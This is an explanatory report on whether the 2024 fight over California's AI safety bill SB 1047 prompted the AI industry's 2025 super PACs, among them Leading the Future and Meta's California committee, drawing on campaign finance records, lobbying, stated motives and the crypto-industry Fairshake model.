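# Did the Fight over California's SB 1047 Spur the AI Industry's Super PACs?

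## The SB 1047 fight and the claim that it provoked the super PACs

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties and liability on developers of the largest AI models. Much of the technology industry fought it. The state legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. On 25 August 2025, a group that included some of the bill's leading opponents launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million behind it. Meta set up its own committee for California elections the same month. The order of these events does not by itself show that the fight over SB 1047 led to the spending.

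### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced it on 7 February 2024. The text that went to the governor, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applies to a model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing at market prices. A company that fine-tunes such a model (trains it further on new data) is covered only if it uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spends over $10 million doing so. In a July 2024 open letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) wrote that no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26 operations.

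Before training a model of this size, a developer had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol and publish a redacted version. The protocol had to include tests for an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage, or other harms on a similar scale. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and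 up to 30% for a repeat violation.

Wiener described this as "light touch", but the day after the veto, the policy writer Dean Ball called the bill "sweeping" in *What Comes After SB 1047?*. He pointed out that only one of its major provisions, the one on liability, had received much public debate.

SB 1047 had broad support in the legislature. The State Senate passed an early version in May by 32 votes to 1 (Fortune, 2024). The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August with 48 votes in favour, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, and the Senate approved the amended text a day later.

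Newsom vetoed the bill on narrower grounds than most of its opponents had argued. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, more specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he promised to work with the legislature on another approach. Fortune (2024) reported that he wanted a task force under the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a vocal opponent of the bill, to propose new guardrails. The industry had therefore defeated this bill but had no assurance that another would not follow.

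### The campaign against it

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) "spearheaded an all-out campaign" against the bill, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in The American Prospect in August 2024. Much of the campaign was public. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), an interview the firm published in June, a16z partner Anjney Midha told Californians to call their Assembly members and ask for a no vote. He wanted "zero liability at the model layer", with the law aimed at people who misuse AI rather than those who build it. The same month, the startup accelerator Y Combinator and a number of AI startups signed an open letter against the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024).

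Pluribus News reported that Google, OpenAI and Meta also strongly criticized the bill while insisting that they supported reasonable regulation. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) names the investors Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan and Ron Conway as opponents. Conway was unusually well placed because he had supported both Newsom and Wiener. But Elon Musk endorsed the bill, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote after it was amended that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

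Once the bill looked certain to pass, its opponents turned to Governor Newsom. According to Lovely, a16z hired the lobbyist Jason Kinney, whose birthday dinner Newsom had attended in breach of the state's COVID rules. Y Combinator, which had never formally lobbied in California, hired a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom. On 15 August eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom for a veto, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, came out against the bill the next day. Lovely counted $4.2 million in career donations to three of the eight, Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, from AI companies, AI investors and software firms whose trade groups opposed the bill. That total is limited evidence of influence, because it covers whole careers and includes gifts from the companies' employees, and because all three members represented parts of Silicon Valley.

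The California Chamber of Commerce supplied a poll in which interviewers told voters that small startups could face fines in the tens of millions of dollars if they did not carry out orders from "state bureaucrats", and that the bill might drive companies out of the state, before asking their opinion. Even so, only 46% opposed the bill, with 28% in favour. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked a question that was also slanted, but much less so. It described the bill in terms of safety tests and liability for catastrophes, and 70% of respondents supported it.

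Several of the opponents' factual claims were wrong, or became wrong as Wiener amended the bill. Y Combinator wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener replied that they could be prosecuted only for perjury, which requires a deliberate lie, not a mistaken forecast. In its reply to him on 2 August, a16z (2024) made a better argument. It said company officers would have to swear, under penalty of perjury, to statements about risk that nobody can make precisely, and might be prosecuted for leaving out some remote disaster. This objection soon stopped applying because the perjury penalties were in the bill's initial version, as Kohler and Klaus (2024) point out in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*. The final text requires a signed statement of compliance instead.

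Both sides overstated their case about startups. Wiener said the $100 million threshold excluded them altogether. a16z fairly countered that many AI startups, including several of its own, had raised well over that sum to pay for training. The firm also read the bill as covering anyone who modified a large model in any way, but the final text defines a developer as someone who trains a covered model or spends more than $10 million fine-tuning one. A small company adapting another firm's model would therefore have had no duties as a developer.

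The dispute over open models, which anyone can download and change, is harder to judge. Midha predicted that the bill would leave American open-source research "completely crushed". A more measured letter to Wiener, on the website of the House Science Committee Democrats, warned that developers would stop releasing models if the law held them liable for what others did with them. Wiener had by then amended the bill so that developers no longer had to be able to shut down a model that had left their possession. But the final text still made developers test for what others might do with modified copies, and a company that released a model openly would have carried some risk it could no longer control. *Lies and deception*, a newsletter article about a16z's part in the campaign, accuses the firm of "making things up". The accusation fits Y Combinator's sentence about jail better than it fits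 a16z's August letter.

All of this was lobbying, aimed first at a few dozen legislators and then at the governor. The opponents paid for lobbyists, letters and a poll, but they did not set up a committee to unseat anyone who had voted for the bill.

### How super PACs work

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates but may not donate to them or coordinate with them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) traces the growth of such spending to the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*. Super PACs report their donors to the authorities. Many have sister organisations, usually nonprofits, that can also spend on elections but need not disclose their donors, which is why their spending is called "dark money". Leading the Future has both a super PAC and a sister organisation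 of this kind.

The money tends to matter most in a primary, where a party's voters choose its candidate. Fewer people vote, the party label does not help them tell the candidates apart, and in a district that one party always wins, the primary in effect decides the seat. There is also less opposing money. Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) notes that the two parties' main super PACs, the only ones that can compete with the big outside groups, rarely spend large sums in primaries. The AI committees' spending in 2026 fit this pattern. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

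Because of the super PACs, a legislator who supports a bill like SB 1047 in 2026 could face millions of dollars of opposing advertising in the next primary, whereas supporters of SB 1047 in 2024 risked unpleasant meetings and a hostile open letter.

### Two versions of the claim

The claim that the SB 1047 fight provoked the super PACs can be read in a strong or a weak sense. In the strong sense, nobody would have formed the super PACs without the fight, or at least not at that time and size. In the weak sense, the fight was one of several causes, and the allies, arguments and successor bills that came out of it made the super PACs more likely or larger.

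The strong version of the claim is easier to infer than to find in print. The closest article is *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics*, published in the week of the launch by Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. Transformer recalled that a16z had "masterminded a campaign to kill SB 1047", noted Conway's involvement in both efforts, and wrote that the network's partners "already have a grim track record". These points concern who the backers are and how they operate. The article doesn't claim that one campaign caused the other, and it says the network is modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network in the 2024 elections. A later Transformer article, *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*, goes further and traces both tactics and personnel to crypto.

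No public statement has turned up in which a founder of Leading the Future names SB 1047 as the reason for creating it.

There is a partial argument for the weak version of the claim. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, said in a press release on the California State Senate website that the bill had "inspired a national movement for action on AI safety". A year later, *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* (Jenkins, 2025) presented the new super PACs as the industry's escalation against state regulation in general. Together, these accounts give a causal chain from SB 1047 to bills elsewhere (and to Wiener's own SB 53 in 2025), and from those bills to the money. Midha had predicted something similar in June 2024, when he warned of "a national battle", although he expected it to follow if the bill passed.

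The link from SB 1047 to the other bills is the doubtful one. Calvin was speaking on the day his side lost and had good reason to play up what it had achieved. By December 2024, according to the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, lawmakers had considered about 600 AI proposals in 45 states within a year, in addition to 120 federal ones. Those legislators were at work while SB 1047 was pending, and many of them would surely have written their bills without it.

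Four tests can help distinguish the versions of the claim in the three most important cases: Leading the Future, Meta's committee, and the campaign against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act on AI safety.

- Timing. Did the founders act soon after the fight, or only once something else had happened?
- Stated motives. What reasons did they give? Silence about SB 1047 is weaker evidence than an admission would be, because people raising political money prefer to talk about the next threat.
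- Shared people and money. A firm with large AI investments would probably turn up in both campaigns whatever the link between them, so overlap alone proves little. It is worth looking also at who fought the bill and then stayed out of the super PACs, and at who paid for the super PACs without having been prominent in 2024.
- Choice of targets. A committee born of SB 1047 ought to go after Wiener and the legislators who stood by him, or at least after sponsors of bills much like his.

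### The eleven-month gap

The timing weighs heavily against the strong version of the claim, though less heavily than the length of the gap alone suggests. SB 1047's opponents had won, and at least one sounded ready to step back. Martin Casado, an a16z partner and one of the bill's most forceful critics, spoke at a Fortune conference ten weeks after the veto. Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*, reported that he was tired of venture capitalists taking the lead on regulation. "So I should be a voice, but I should not drive the conversation," he said, and he hoped that academics and technologists would inform policymakers from then on.

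Casado's remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that SB 1047 had already made his firm determined to spend on elections. But he was one partner speaking at a conference about who should advise lawmakers, and he did not mention campaign money. Someone tired of arguing in public may also be more willing to pay professionals to do it.

The election calendar explains part of the delay. Newsom vetoed the bill five weeks before the November 2024 elections, too late to build a large operation for them, and the next congressional elections were two years away. Planning also began before the launch. According to Transformer, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had joined "initial conversations earlier in the year". The first talks therefore came less than eleven months after the veto, perhaps much less.

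Other events in that interval could also explain the super PACs. The crypto super PAC Fairshake won almost all the races it spent on in 2024. Campaign Legal Center dates the AI industry's heavy political spending from late 2024, when companies began giving to the incoming Trump administration, and credits the crypto industry with the electoral model. In July 2025 the US Senate removed the federal moratorium, a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, from a budget bill, and Leading the Future launched less than two months later. If the first conversations took place in the spring, the Senate's vote cannot have started them, but it could have affected how much the donors were willing to commit. All of these events came closer to the launch than the veto did. The dates are consistent with the weak version, but they are equally consistent with SB 1047 having played no part.

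## Leading the Future: its founders, money and stated reasons

The Wall Street Journal reported that Leading the Future grew out of talks between Collin McCune, head of government affairs at a16z, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane. Both companies had successfully opposed SB 1047. *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that both also supported the federal moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium failed less than two months before Leading the Future launched. McCune has since given that defeat, not the earlier win over SB 1047, as a reason for a16z's donation.

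### The launch

The committee's financial records start on 15 August 2025, ten days before it went public. According to the launch announcement in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), supporters had already committed more than $100 million. They included a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, Ron Conway, Joe Lonsdale (an investor and Palantir co-founder), and the AI search company Perplexity. The announcement said the network would oppose both policies that "stifle innovation" and the people who support them.

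Two political consultants run the network, one from each party. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a Republican digital firm. Josh Vlasto worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo and then became a spokesman for Fairshake. The network's lead committee collects most of the money and passes it to Think Big, which spends on Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which spends on Republican ones. The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns. Gizmodo reported that it wants a "uniform national approach" to regulation. Late in the 2026 campaign the network added another committee, Building the Future, to support candidates who favour data centres.

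The first four states were New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Transformer pointed out that AI companies were then preparing for legislative fights in New York and California, where the RAISE Act and SB 53 had not yet become law. a16z was also backing a separate group, the American Innovators Network, to oppose AI regulation in New York. The founders therefore had state bills in mind from the start, including SB 53, by the senator who wrote SB 1047.

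### Pledges and receipts

The $100 million was the total pledged. By launch day the lead committee had received $25.1 million: $25 million from a16z and $100,000 from Perplexity, both on 22 August. The Brockmans each gave $12.5 million on 12 September. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists no other income for 2025 except bank interest.

The network itself claimed much higher totals than this: $125 million for 2025, according to NOTUS, and more than $140 million by the following spring, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

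| Date | Total the network announced | Contributions to the lead committee by then |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, August 2025 | Over $100 million "committed" | $25.1 million |
| End of 2025 | $125 million raised | $50.1 million |
| April 2026 | Over $140 million raised | $75.1 million |

The two columns don't cover the same organisations. The announced totals include nonprofits and other affiliates, so some of the difference may be money that never went through the lead committee, but some had probably been pledged and not yet paid. The network said it entered 2026 with $70 million in cash. If it had received $125 million, it must have spent $55 million before the election year began. The lead committee's running costs for 2025 were only $539,000, and it sent the two party arms their first $5 million each in mid-December. Build American AI would have had to spend very heavily to account for the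 rest.

In February 2026 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, each gave another $12.5 million. After that, the lead committee's disclosed contributions stopped growing. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) puts the committee's income at $75.5 million by the end of March, apparently including interest. Another tracker, Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, most recently lists a total of $75.1 million.

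These records show little money from the other named backers. Conway gave $500,000 in October 2025, apparently to Think Big, since the lead committee did not report it. Lonsdale does not appear in the lead committee's 2025 filing either, although the network named him to NOTUS as a main donor. He may have given to an arm of the network or to the nonprofit. Citation Needed gives $80.8 million for the committees combined, but this seems to count a $5 million transfer to Think Big twice. Counting the transfer once, outside donors gave just under $76 million, about 99% of it from a16z, its founders and the Brockmans. The super PAC's size is therefore largely the result of two decisions, one at a16z and one by the Brockmans.

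The network has spent $37.6 million on 50 federal races. Half supported Republicans and 28% supported Democrats. The remaining $8.2 million was spent against Alex Bores, the only candidate it opposed. Bot Mutiny, summarising The Intercept's analysis, reported that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that such payments evade the rules on disclosing where money goes, but it did not question who the donors were.

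### Brockman's gift and OpenAI

OpenAI is not among the disclosed donors. The Brockmans gave as individuals, and the company did not immediately respond when Fortune asked about the launch. The blog Astral Codex Ten guessed that Brockman, who is less well known than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the money so that the company could avoid being associated with it. That is speculation, but the gift was connected to OpenAI. Lehane took part in the early talks and advised Brockman on his political spending, and Brockman has described that spending as serving OpenAI's mission.

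Brockman's part complicates any attempt to trace the super PAC to SB 1047. He and his wife gave a third of the disclosed money but had no visible role in the fight over the bill. Although OpenAI criticised the bill, press accounts of the campaign against it name investors, not Brockman. Y Combinator, one of the loudest opponents, is not among the network's announced backers. The other two thirds of the money, however, came from a16z and its founders, who had done more than anyone to stop the bill.

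### McCune's explanation

McCune gave the fullest account of a16z's motives in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, a September 2025 episode of the firm's podcast. Asked about the moratorium, he said it failed partly because Republicans were passing the budget bill without Democratic votes, so one or two Republican senators could defeat the provision. He also blamed opponents he described as the "doomer" or "safety" crowd, and a public belief, which he called a misinterpretation, that the moratorium would have blocked all state AI laws.

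But "more so than anything", he said, the industry and its allies were "just not organized well enough", which he called "eye-opening". In the months since, he and others had taken "a long, hard look" at what they would need the next time, and had decided to argue their case in public more, agree on a position with larger and smaller companies, and build up their political advocacy. Building up that advocacy was "part of the reason" for the donation to Leading the Future, he said.

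This is good evidence because McCune had helped to start the network, spoke within weeks of the donation, and linked it to a particular event without being asked about the donation. But "part of the reason" allows for other reasons, and someone recruiting donors for a fight over federal law has an obvious motive to talk about the last federal defeat.

McCune also gives a longer history of the conflict, starting in 2023. He says AI executives asked for regulation and talked about catastrophe in Senate hearings that autumn, which "spooked Capitol Hill". President Biden's executive order on AI followed, and then "bad bills" in the states. He sees ten years of spending by effective altruists behind all this. They belong to a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has funded much work on AI risk. He says their money "dwarfed" the industry's and that a16z was "playing catch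 up".

McCune gives no figures for that comparison, which sets a decade of grants to think tanks and nonprofits against political spending that had barely begun. The comparison also does not fit the 2026 elections. In July 2026, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* found that groups focused on AI safety and transparency were "far behind industry fundraising". Still, the remark is evidence that a16z thought it was responding to a movement, and SB 1047 would have been one product of that movement.

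Neither McCune nor Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, names SB 1047 in the podcast, but two passages come close. Perault lists ideas that were circulating when the firm was building its policy team, including audits, as well as disclosure rules triggered by a computing threshold. SB 1047 had a computing threshold and required audits, but he is describing a whole range of proposals. McCune says a 50-state "patchwork" of laws has been the firm's biggest fight for "the last year and a half or so". A year and a half before September 2025 is roughly March 2024, a month after Wiener introduced the bill. McCune very likely had SB 1047 partly in mind, given how much effort a16z put into defeating it.

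McCune also attributes a16z's decision to build up its policy team to a meeting at which, he says, Biden administration officials told Andreessen and Horowitz that only two or three companies would be able to compete in AI and that the government would keep them under tight control. He calls this the "most alarming" thing the firm heard from that administration, but he does not tie it directly to the super PAC.

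The statements at the launch were more general. Moffatt and Vlasto said a "vast force" wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation", and that their network would be the "counterforce". McCune wrote that the wrong policies could make America lose its lead in AI, and with it economic strength and national security. These are campaign messages, but the word "patchwork" fits what he said on the podcast, where he complained more about many states making rules than about any one bill.

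### The Fairshake model

The crypto industry's success explains much that the SB 1047 fight does not. According to Astral Codex Ten, most industry groups before 2024 gave money to incumbents who were sure to win, or to both sides in a close race, hoping for goodwill later. Fairshake did this too, but it also picked a few prominent critics of crypto and spent huge sums against them. A person familiar with its approach told The New Yorker that Fairshake would help you if you were a pro-crypto politician and "tear you apart" if you were not.

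The best-known case was Katie Porter, a California congresswoman running for the Senate. Fairshake spent $10 million on primary advertisements that did not mention crypto and attacked her on other grounds, such as her treatment of her staff. She came third. Fairshake also backed the Republican who beat Senator Sherrod Brown in Ohio. Porter might well have lost anyway, as Astral Codex Ten concedes, and Fairshake's record of winning almost every race overstates its influence because it supported many safe incumbents. But other politicians could see what had happened to Porter, which made the threat credible. By the summer of 2025 Congress had begun to pass the industry's bills.

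Leading the Future shares a donor, key people and a structure with Fairshake, as well as the general idea. a16z had been one of Fairshake's largest donors. Vlasto had been Fairshake's spokesman since 2023. Lehane had helped to launch Fairshake and had run much of the political work of Coinbase, a crypto exchange and another major donor. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) observed that both networks combine super PACs with nonprofits. Both also have separate arms for the two parties. The AI committees seem to have copied Fairshake's advertising too. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that researchers had collected more than 175 ads by August 2026 and found that most did not discuss AI as a campaign issue.

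Conway's history shows how closely the crypto and AI efforts overlap. He gave Fairshake $500,000, then broke with it in 2024 in an angry email to a16z's founders and others because it was attacking Brown, a Democrat. A year later he joined the same founders in funding an AI network, again giving $500,000. Between the two donations, he fought SB 1047, so his case fits either explanation.

Fairshake already existed in 2023, and in December of that year a16z announced that it would fund political candidates. Wiener introduced SB 1047 two months later. The firm could have known from his September outline that a bill was coming, but an outline of a state bill is a poor explanation for a national programme of political giving. a16z had the money, the people and the willingness to spend on elections before SB 1047 became a serious threat. This timing is the main reason to think that Leading the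 Future might exist even without the bill.

Fairshake does not explain why the founders turned to AI, or why they did so in 2025. A firm needs something to fear or gain before it spends $50 million. The researcher Molly White suggested commercial rivalry in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), saying the political conflict "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Rivalry may explain why the spending escalated, but it does not explain the founding well. Anthropic gave its $20 million to the opposing side in 2026, and former members of Congress set up that side's super PACs in response to Leading the Future.

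### From SB 1047 to the moratorium and the super PAC

SB 1047 may still have led to the super PAC indirectly. The bill could have inspired others, which made the industry fear a patchwork of state laws. That fear could have led to the proposed moratorium, and the moratorium's defeat to the super PAC. The evidence is much stronger for the later steps than for the earlier ones.

SB 1047 clearly led to SB 53, which Wiener wrote on the same subject after the veto. Its influence on the hundreds of other state bills is mostly inferred. McCune traced many of them to Biden's executive order, which came before SB 1047. Of the state laws, he and Perault discussed Colorado's at most length. It makes companies assess whether a use of AI is high-risk and, if so, look for problems such as bias, which is a different subject from the mass-casualty attacks that SB 1047 addressed. If Wiener had never written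 SB 1047, the industry would still have faced a patchwork of state laws, though probably with fewer safety rules for the largest models.

The launch statement and McCune's remarks both document the founders' fear that state bills would create a patchwork of rules. The worry persisted in April 2026, when Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) linked the industry's record spending to a "growing patchwork of state rules". At first, the founders feared what states might do. Perault said on the podcast that several state bills had looked likely to pass in 2025 and that, as far as he knew, none had. SB 1047 may have mattered most here, because it had shown that a large legislature would pass a strict AI safety bill by a wide margin, over the objections of the state's most important industry, and that one governor's veto might be all that kept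 such a bill from becoming law. This is a reasonable guess about a16z's view, but McCune does not say so.

The link between this fear and the moratorium is partly documented. a16z and OpenAI supported the moratorium, and McCune said a federal standard was a16z's first priority because no technology could survive under 50 sets of rules. This explains why the companies wanted the moratorium, but it does not show that they originated it or that the members of Congress who voted for it had the same reasons. SB 1047 had already failed by then, so the moratorium could only have protected the industry from the bill's successors and from unrelated state laws.

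McCune of a16z has himself linked the Senate's defeat of the moratorium to the super PAC, and the firm paid its $25 million about seven weeks after that defeat. For the Brockmans, the link is inferred from OpenAI's support for the moratorium and Lehane's part in the talks. If those talks began before the defeat, it only prompted the donors to fund a super PAC that was already planned.

The network's later behaviour fits this last step. *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), a CNBC report posted on California Rep. Lieu's website, described the industry's donors as betting that they could influence AI bills in Congress. A donor seeking a federal law to override the states would spend there, while one mainly concerned about another SB 1047 would have more reason to spend in Sacramento. However, the totals from federal filings understate state-level spending.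 In the first quarter of 2026, the lead committee also sent $3 million to a state committee, in Florida rather than California.

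## Meta's super PAC for California elections

If any of the new committees was a response to SB 1047, it was most likely Meta's. Leading the Future was a national network, while Meta's first committee could spend only in California. The legislature there had passed SB 1047 over Meta's strong criticism and was about to pass a successor by the same senator.

### Meta's $20 million

Meta's committee, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California (META California), became public in the last week of August 2025. The company "quietly filed" the paperwork, according to *Meta created its own super PAC to politically kneecap its AI rivals* (Nguyen, 2025). Engadget's *Meta is launching a California super PAC* cites a Politico report that Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, and Greg Maurer, another policy executive, would probably lead it. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through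 its ownership structure, so he can in effect direct the committee's money.

Meta transferred $20 million to its super PAC in July 2025, before the news came out, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). In August the company gave $150,000 to the California Democratic Party and up to $5,900 each to 20 sitting legislators from both parties. It also spent at least $4.6 million on lobbying state officials in 2025, far more than in any other year since it began lobbying in Sacramento in 2010.

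That record implies that Meta lobbied much less in 2024, when SB 1047 was before the legislature. Google, by contrast, spent $10 million in 2024 to defeat AI rules and a bill to fund journalism, and about $3.5 million on lobbying in 2025. Most of Meta's increase seems to have come late in 2025. The journalist Kate Wolffe reported in *Calif. Gov. Gavin Newsom faces tidal wave of tech money* that Meta spent only $219,800 on lobbying in the first six months of that year. If that figure and the full-year total count the same things, about 95% of the year's spending came after June.

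Meta scaled up its spending on state politics in the middle of 2025, just after two events. The US Senate removed the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws at the start of July, and about a week later Wiener expanded SB 53 into a successor to SB 1047. A response to Wiener's bill would tie Meta's spending fairly directly to SB 1047, while a response to the Senate's decision would tie it to state regulation in general. The events were too close together for the timing to show which, if either, prompted the spending.

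Meta explained the committee's purpose in general terms, without mentioning SB 1047 in the statements quoted here. Rice told Nguyen that the committee would back "candidates regardless of party who recognize California's vital role in AI development". He warned that Sacramento's regulation "could stifle innovation, block AI progress, and put California's technology leadership at risk". By March 2026 Meta was describing a broader purpose, telling CalMatters that it wanted to elect candidates who "support and defend the American tech industry". Engadget's report on the launch mentioned a California bill on "critical harm" from AI, the central term in SB 1047, but Engadget included this as background and did not present it as Meta's reason.

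### What SB 53 kept and dropped

In June 2025, the experts Newsom had convened after the veto recommended that the state concentrate on making developers more open about their safety practices. Wiener rewrote SB 53 along those lines. He kept SB 1047's focus on catastrophes caused by the most powerful models, its threshold of 10^26 operations, and its protection for whistleblowers, but dropped most of the provisions that would have let the state interfere with a model's release.

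| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Developers of models above the computing threshold with revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and publish a redacted version | Publish one and follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No equivalent ban |
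| Shutdown capability and yearly outside audit | Required | Not required |
| Reporting safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

Meta had less to fear from SB 53 than from SB 1047. SB 1047 would have required developers to test for what others might do with modified copies of their models. That would have burdened Meta, which had released its Llama models openly, more than a company that kept its models private. SB 53 has no such requirement, and its $1 million penalty is trivial for a company that, according to CalMatters, took in $201 billion in 2025.

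Meta lobbied against SB 53 earlier in 2025, according to TechBriefly's *Meta launches super PAC to back pro-AI candidates* (2025). In late September, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, Meta spokesperson Rachel Holland would not tell Wolffe whether the company opposed any particular bill. She said only that many state proposals were poorly crafted and would stifle innovation. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

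Meta seems unlikely to have put up $20 million over the contents of SB 53 alone. The company may have worried more that a legislature that had passed both bills might later pass another one closer to SB 1047. That would link the super PAC to SB 1047, though the link is an inference.

### Bills closer to Meta's business

SB 53 was one of more than 50 AI-related bills introduced in California in 2025, according to Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*. Several of the others would have affected Meta's products more directly than SB 53 did.

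- AB 1064 would have kept companion chatbots away from children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexual conversation. Newsom vetoed it.
- SB 243 set weaker rules for companion chatbots. Wolffe reported that child-safety groups withdrew their support after what one campaigner described as industry-led changes at the end of the session. Newsom signed it.
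- Another bill required warning labels on social media, and Newsom signed that too.
- SB 7 would have limited employers' use of automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Newsom vetoed it.

Meta owns Instagram and Facebook and offers chatbots to their users, so AB 1064 and the warning labels affected its main business. The Tech Oversight Project's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge* described the industry's campaign against AB 1064 as a "blitz" of lobbyists, advertisements and new super PACs. The group campaigns for regulation and was pressing Newsom to sign the bill, but it was writing during the fight, which was about children.

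Its director, Sacha Haworth, also thought the timing was deliberate. Meta's committee and Leading the Future became public just as the legislature was finishing its session, shortly before Newsom had to decide which bills to sign. "It was designed for maximum intimidation," she told Nguyen. The dates are consistent with her view, and a large political fund can frighten legislators before anyone spends it. But Newsom signed SB 53 anyway, and the coming elections would have been reason enough to organise that summer.

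Meta had disputes with California's government well before SB 1047. On a page about its political work, Meta states that the two committees it created in 2025 will support state candidates "aligned with Meta's policy priorities", which it lists as privacy, young users, legal protection for what users post, competition, platform integrity, AI, and economic growth. On young users, it complains of a "patchwork" of laws and wants app stores, rather than apps like its own, to verify ages and obtain parents' consent. These priorities would have given Meta reasons to influence California's elections even without an AI safety bill. They leave open why it acted in 2025 and why it spoke mostly about AI when it did.

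The 2026 governor's race is a weaker explanation for Meta's super PAC. Newsom could not run again, and his successor would hold the veto power he had used to stop SB 1047, so reporters mentioned the race when Meta's plans came out. The technology industry's favourite, San Jose mayor Matt Mahan, conceded minutes after the polls closed in the June primary. *Tech Billionaires Have Poured Historic Sums Into California Races* (Greene, 2026) names Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and Stripe's Patrick Collison among Mahan's donors, but not Meta.

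### Why Meta did not join Leading the Future

Leading the Future did not answer when Nguyen asked whether it had invited Meta. Haworth guessed that it had not, because Zuckerberg had been trying to hire away other companies' researchers, especially OpenAI's, with offers in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, also put this explanation high on his list of hypotheses, though neither he nor Haworth claimed inside knowledge.

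A simpler reason for Meta to act alone is control. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center pointed out that Meta could add partners at any time but would then have to share decisions with them. On its own, it could oppose a candidate who was friendly to AI in general but favoured a competitor's position, such as on open models. Zuckerberg also had a history of setting up his own advocacy groups. He led the founding of FWD.us, an immigration reform group, and Meta was the main funder of the American Edge Project, which fought antitrust bills in 2022.

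Rivalry and a desire for control can explain why there were two organisations, but not why Meta wanted one at all, so they don't show whether the fight over SB 1047 was a reason.

### Beyond California

In late September 2025, about a month after the California committee became public, Meta launched the American Technology Excellence Project to support state candidates across the country. Meta was now funding two of the three super PACs that had appeared within weeks, as Jenkins noted. By February 2026 it had put $65 million into the two, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). If the California committee still had only its original $20 million, the national one had received $45 million. Meta also added Forge the Future Project for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats, and started with races in Texas and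 Illinois.

California alone therefore doesn't explain most of Meta's spending. The company described the threat as a flood of burdensome AI bills from state governments, much as Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future had objected to a patchwork of state laws. Meta began in California, and its experience there could have persuaded it to act elsewhere. But California is also Meta's home state and had an unusually active legislature, so it would have been the obvious place to start even if Wiener had never written SB 1047.

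### Where the money went in 2026

It is unclear how much of the $20 million the California committee spent directly on candidates, or on which ones. A list of top donors from the state's campaign finance regulator, FPPC (2026), shows that the committee gave $602,000 to a fund that also received $500,000 from Meta's rival OpenAI and $1 million each from Airbnb and two carpenters' union committees.

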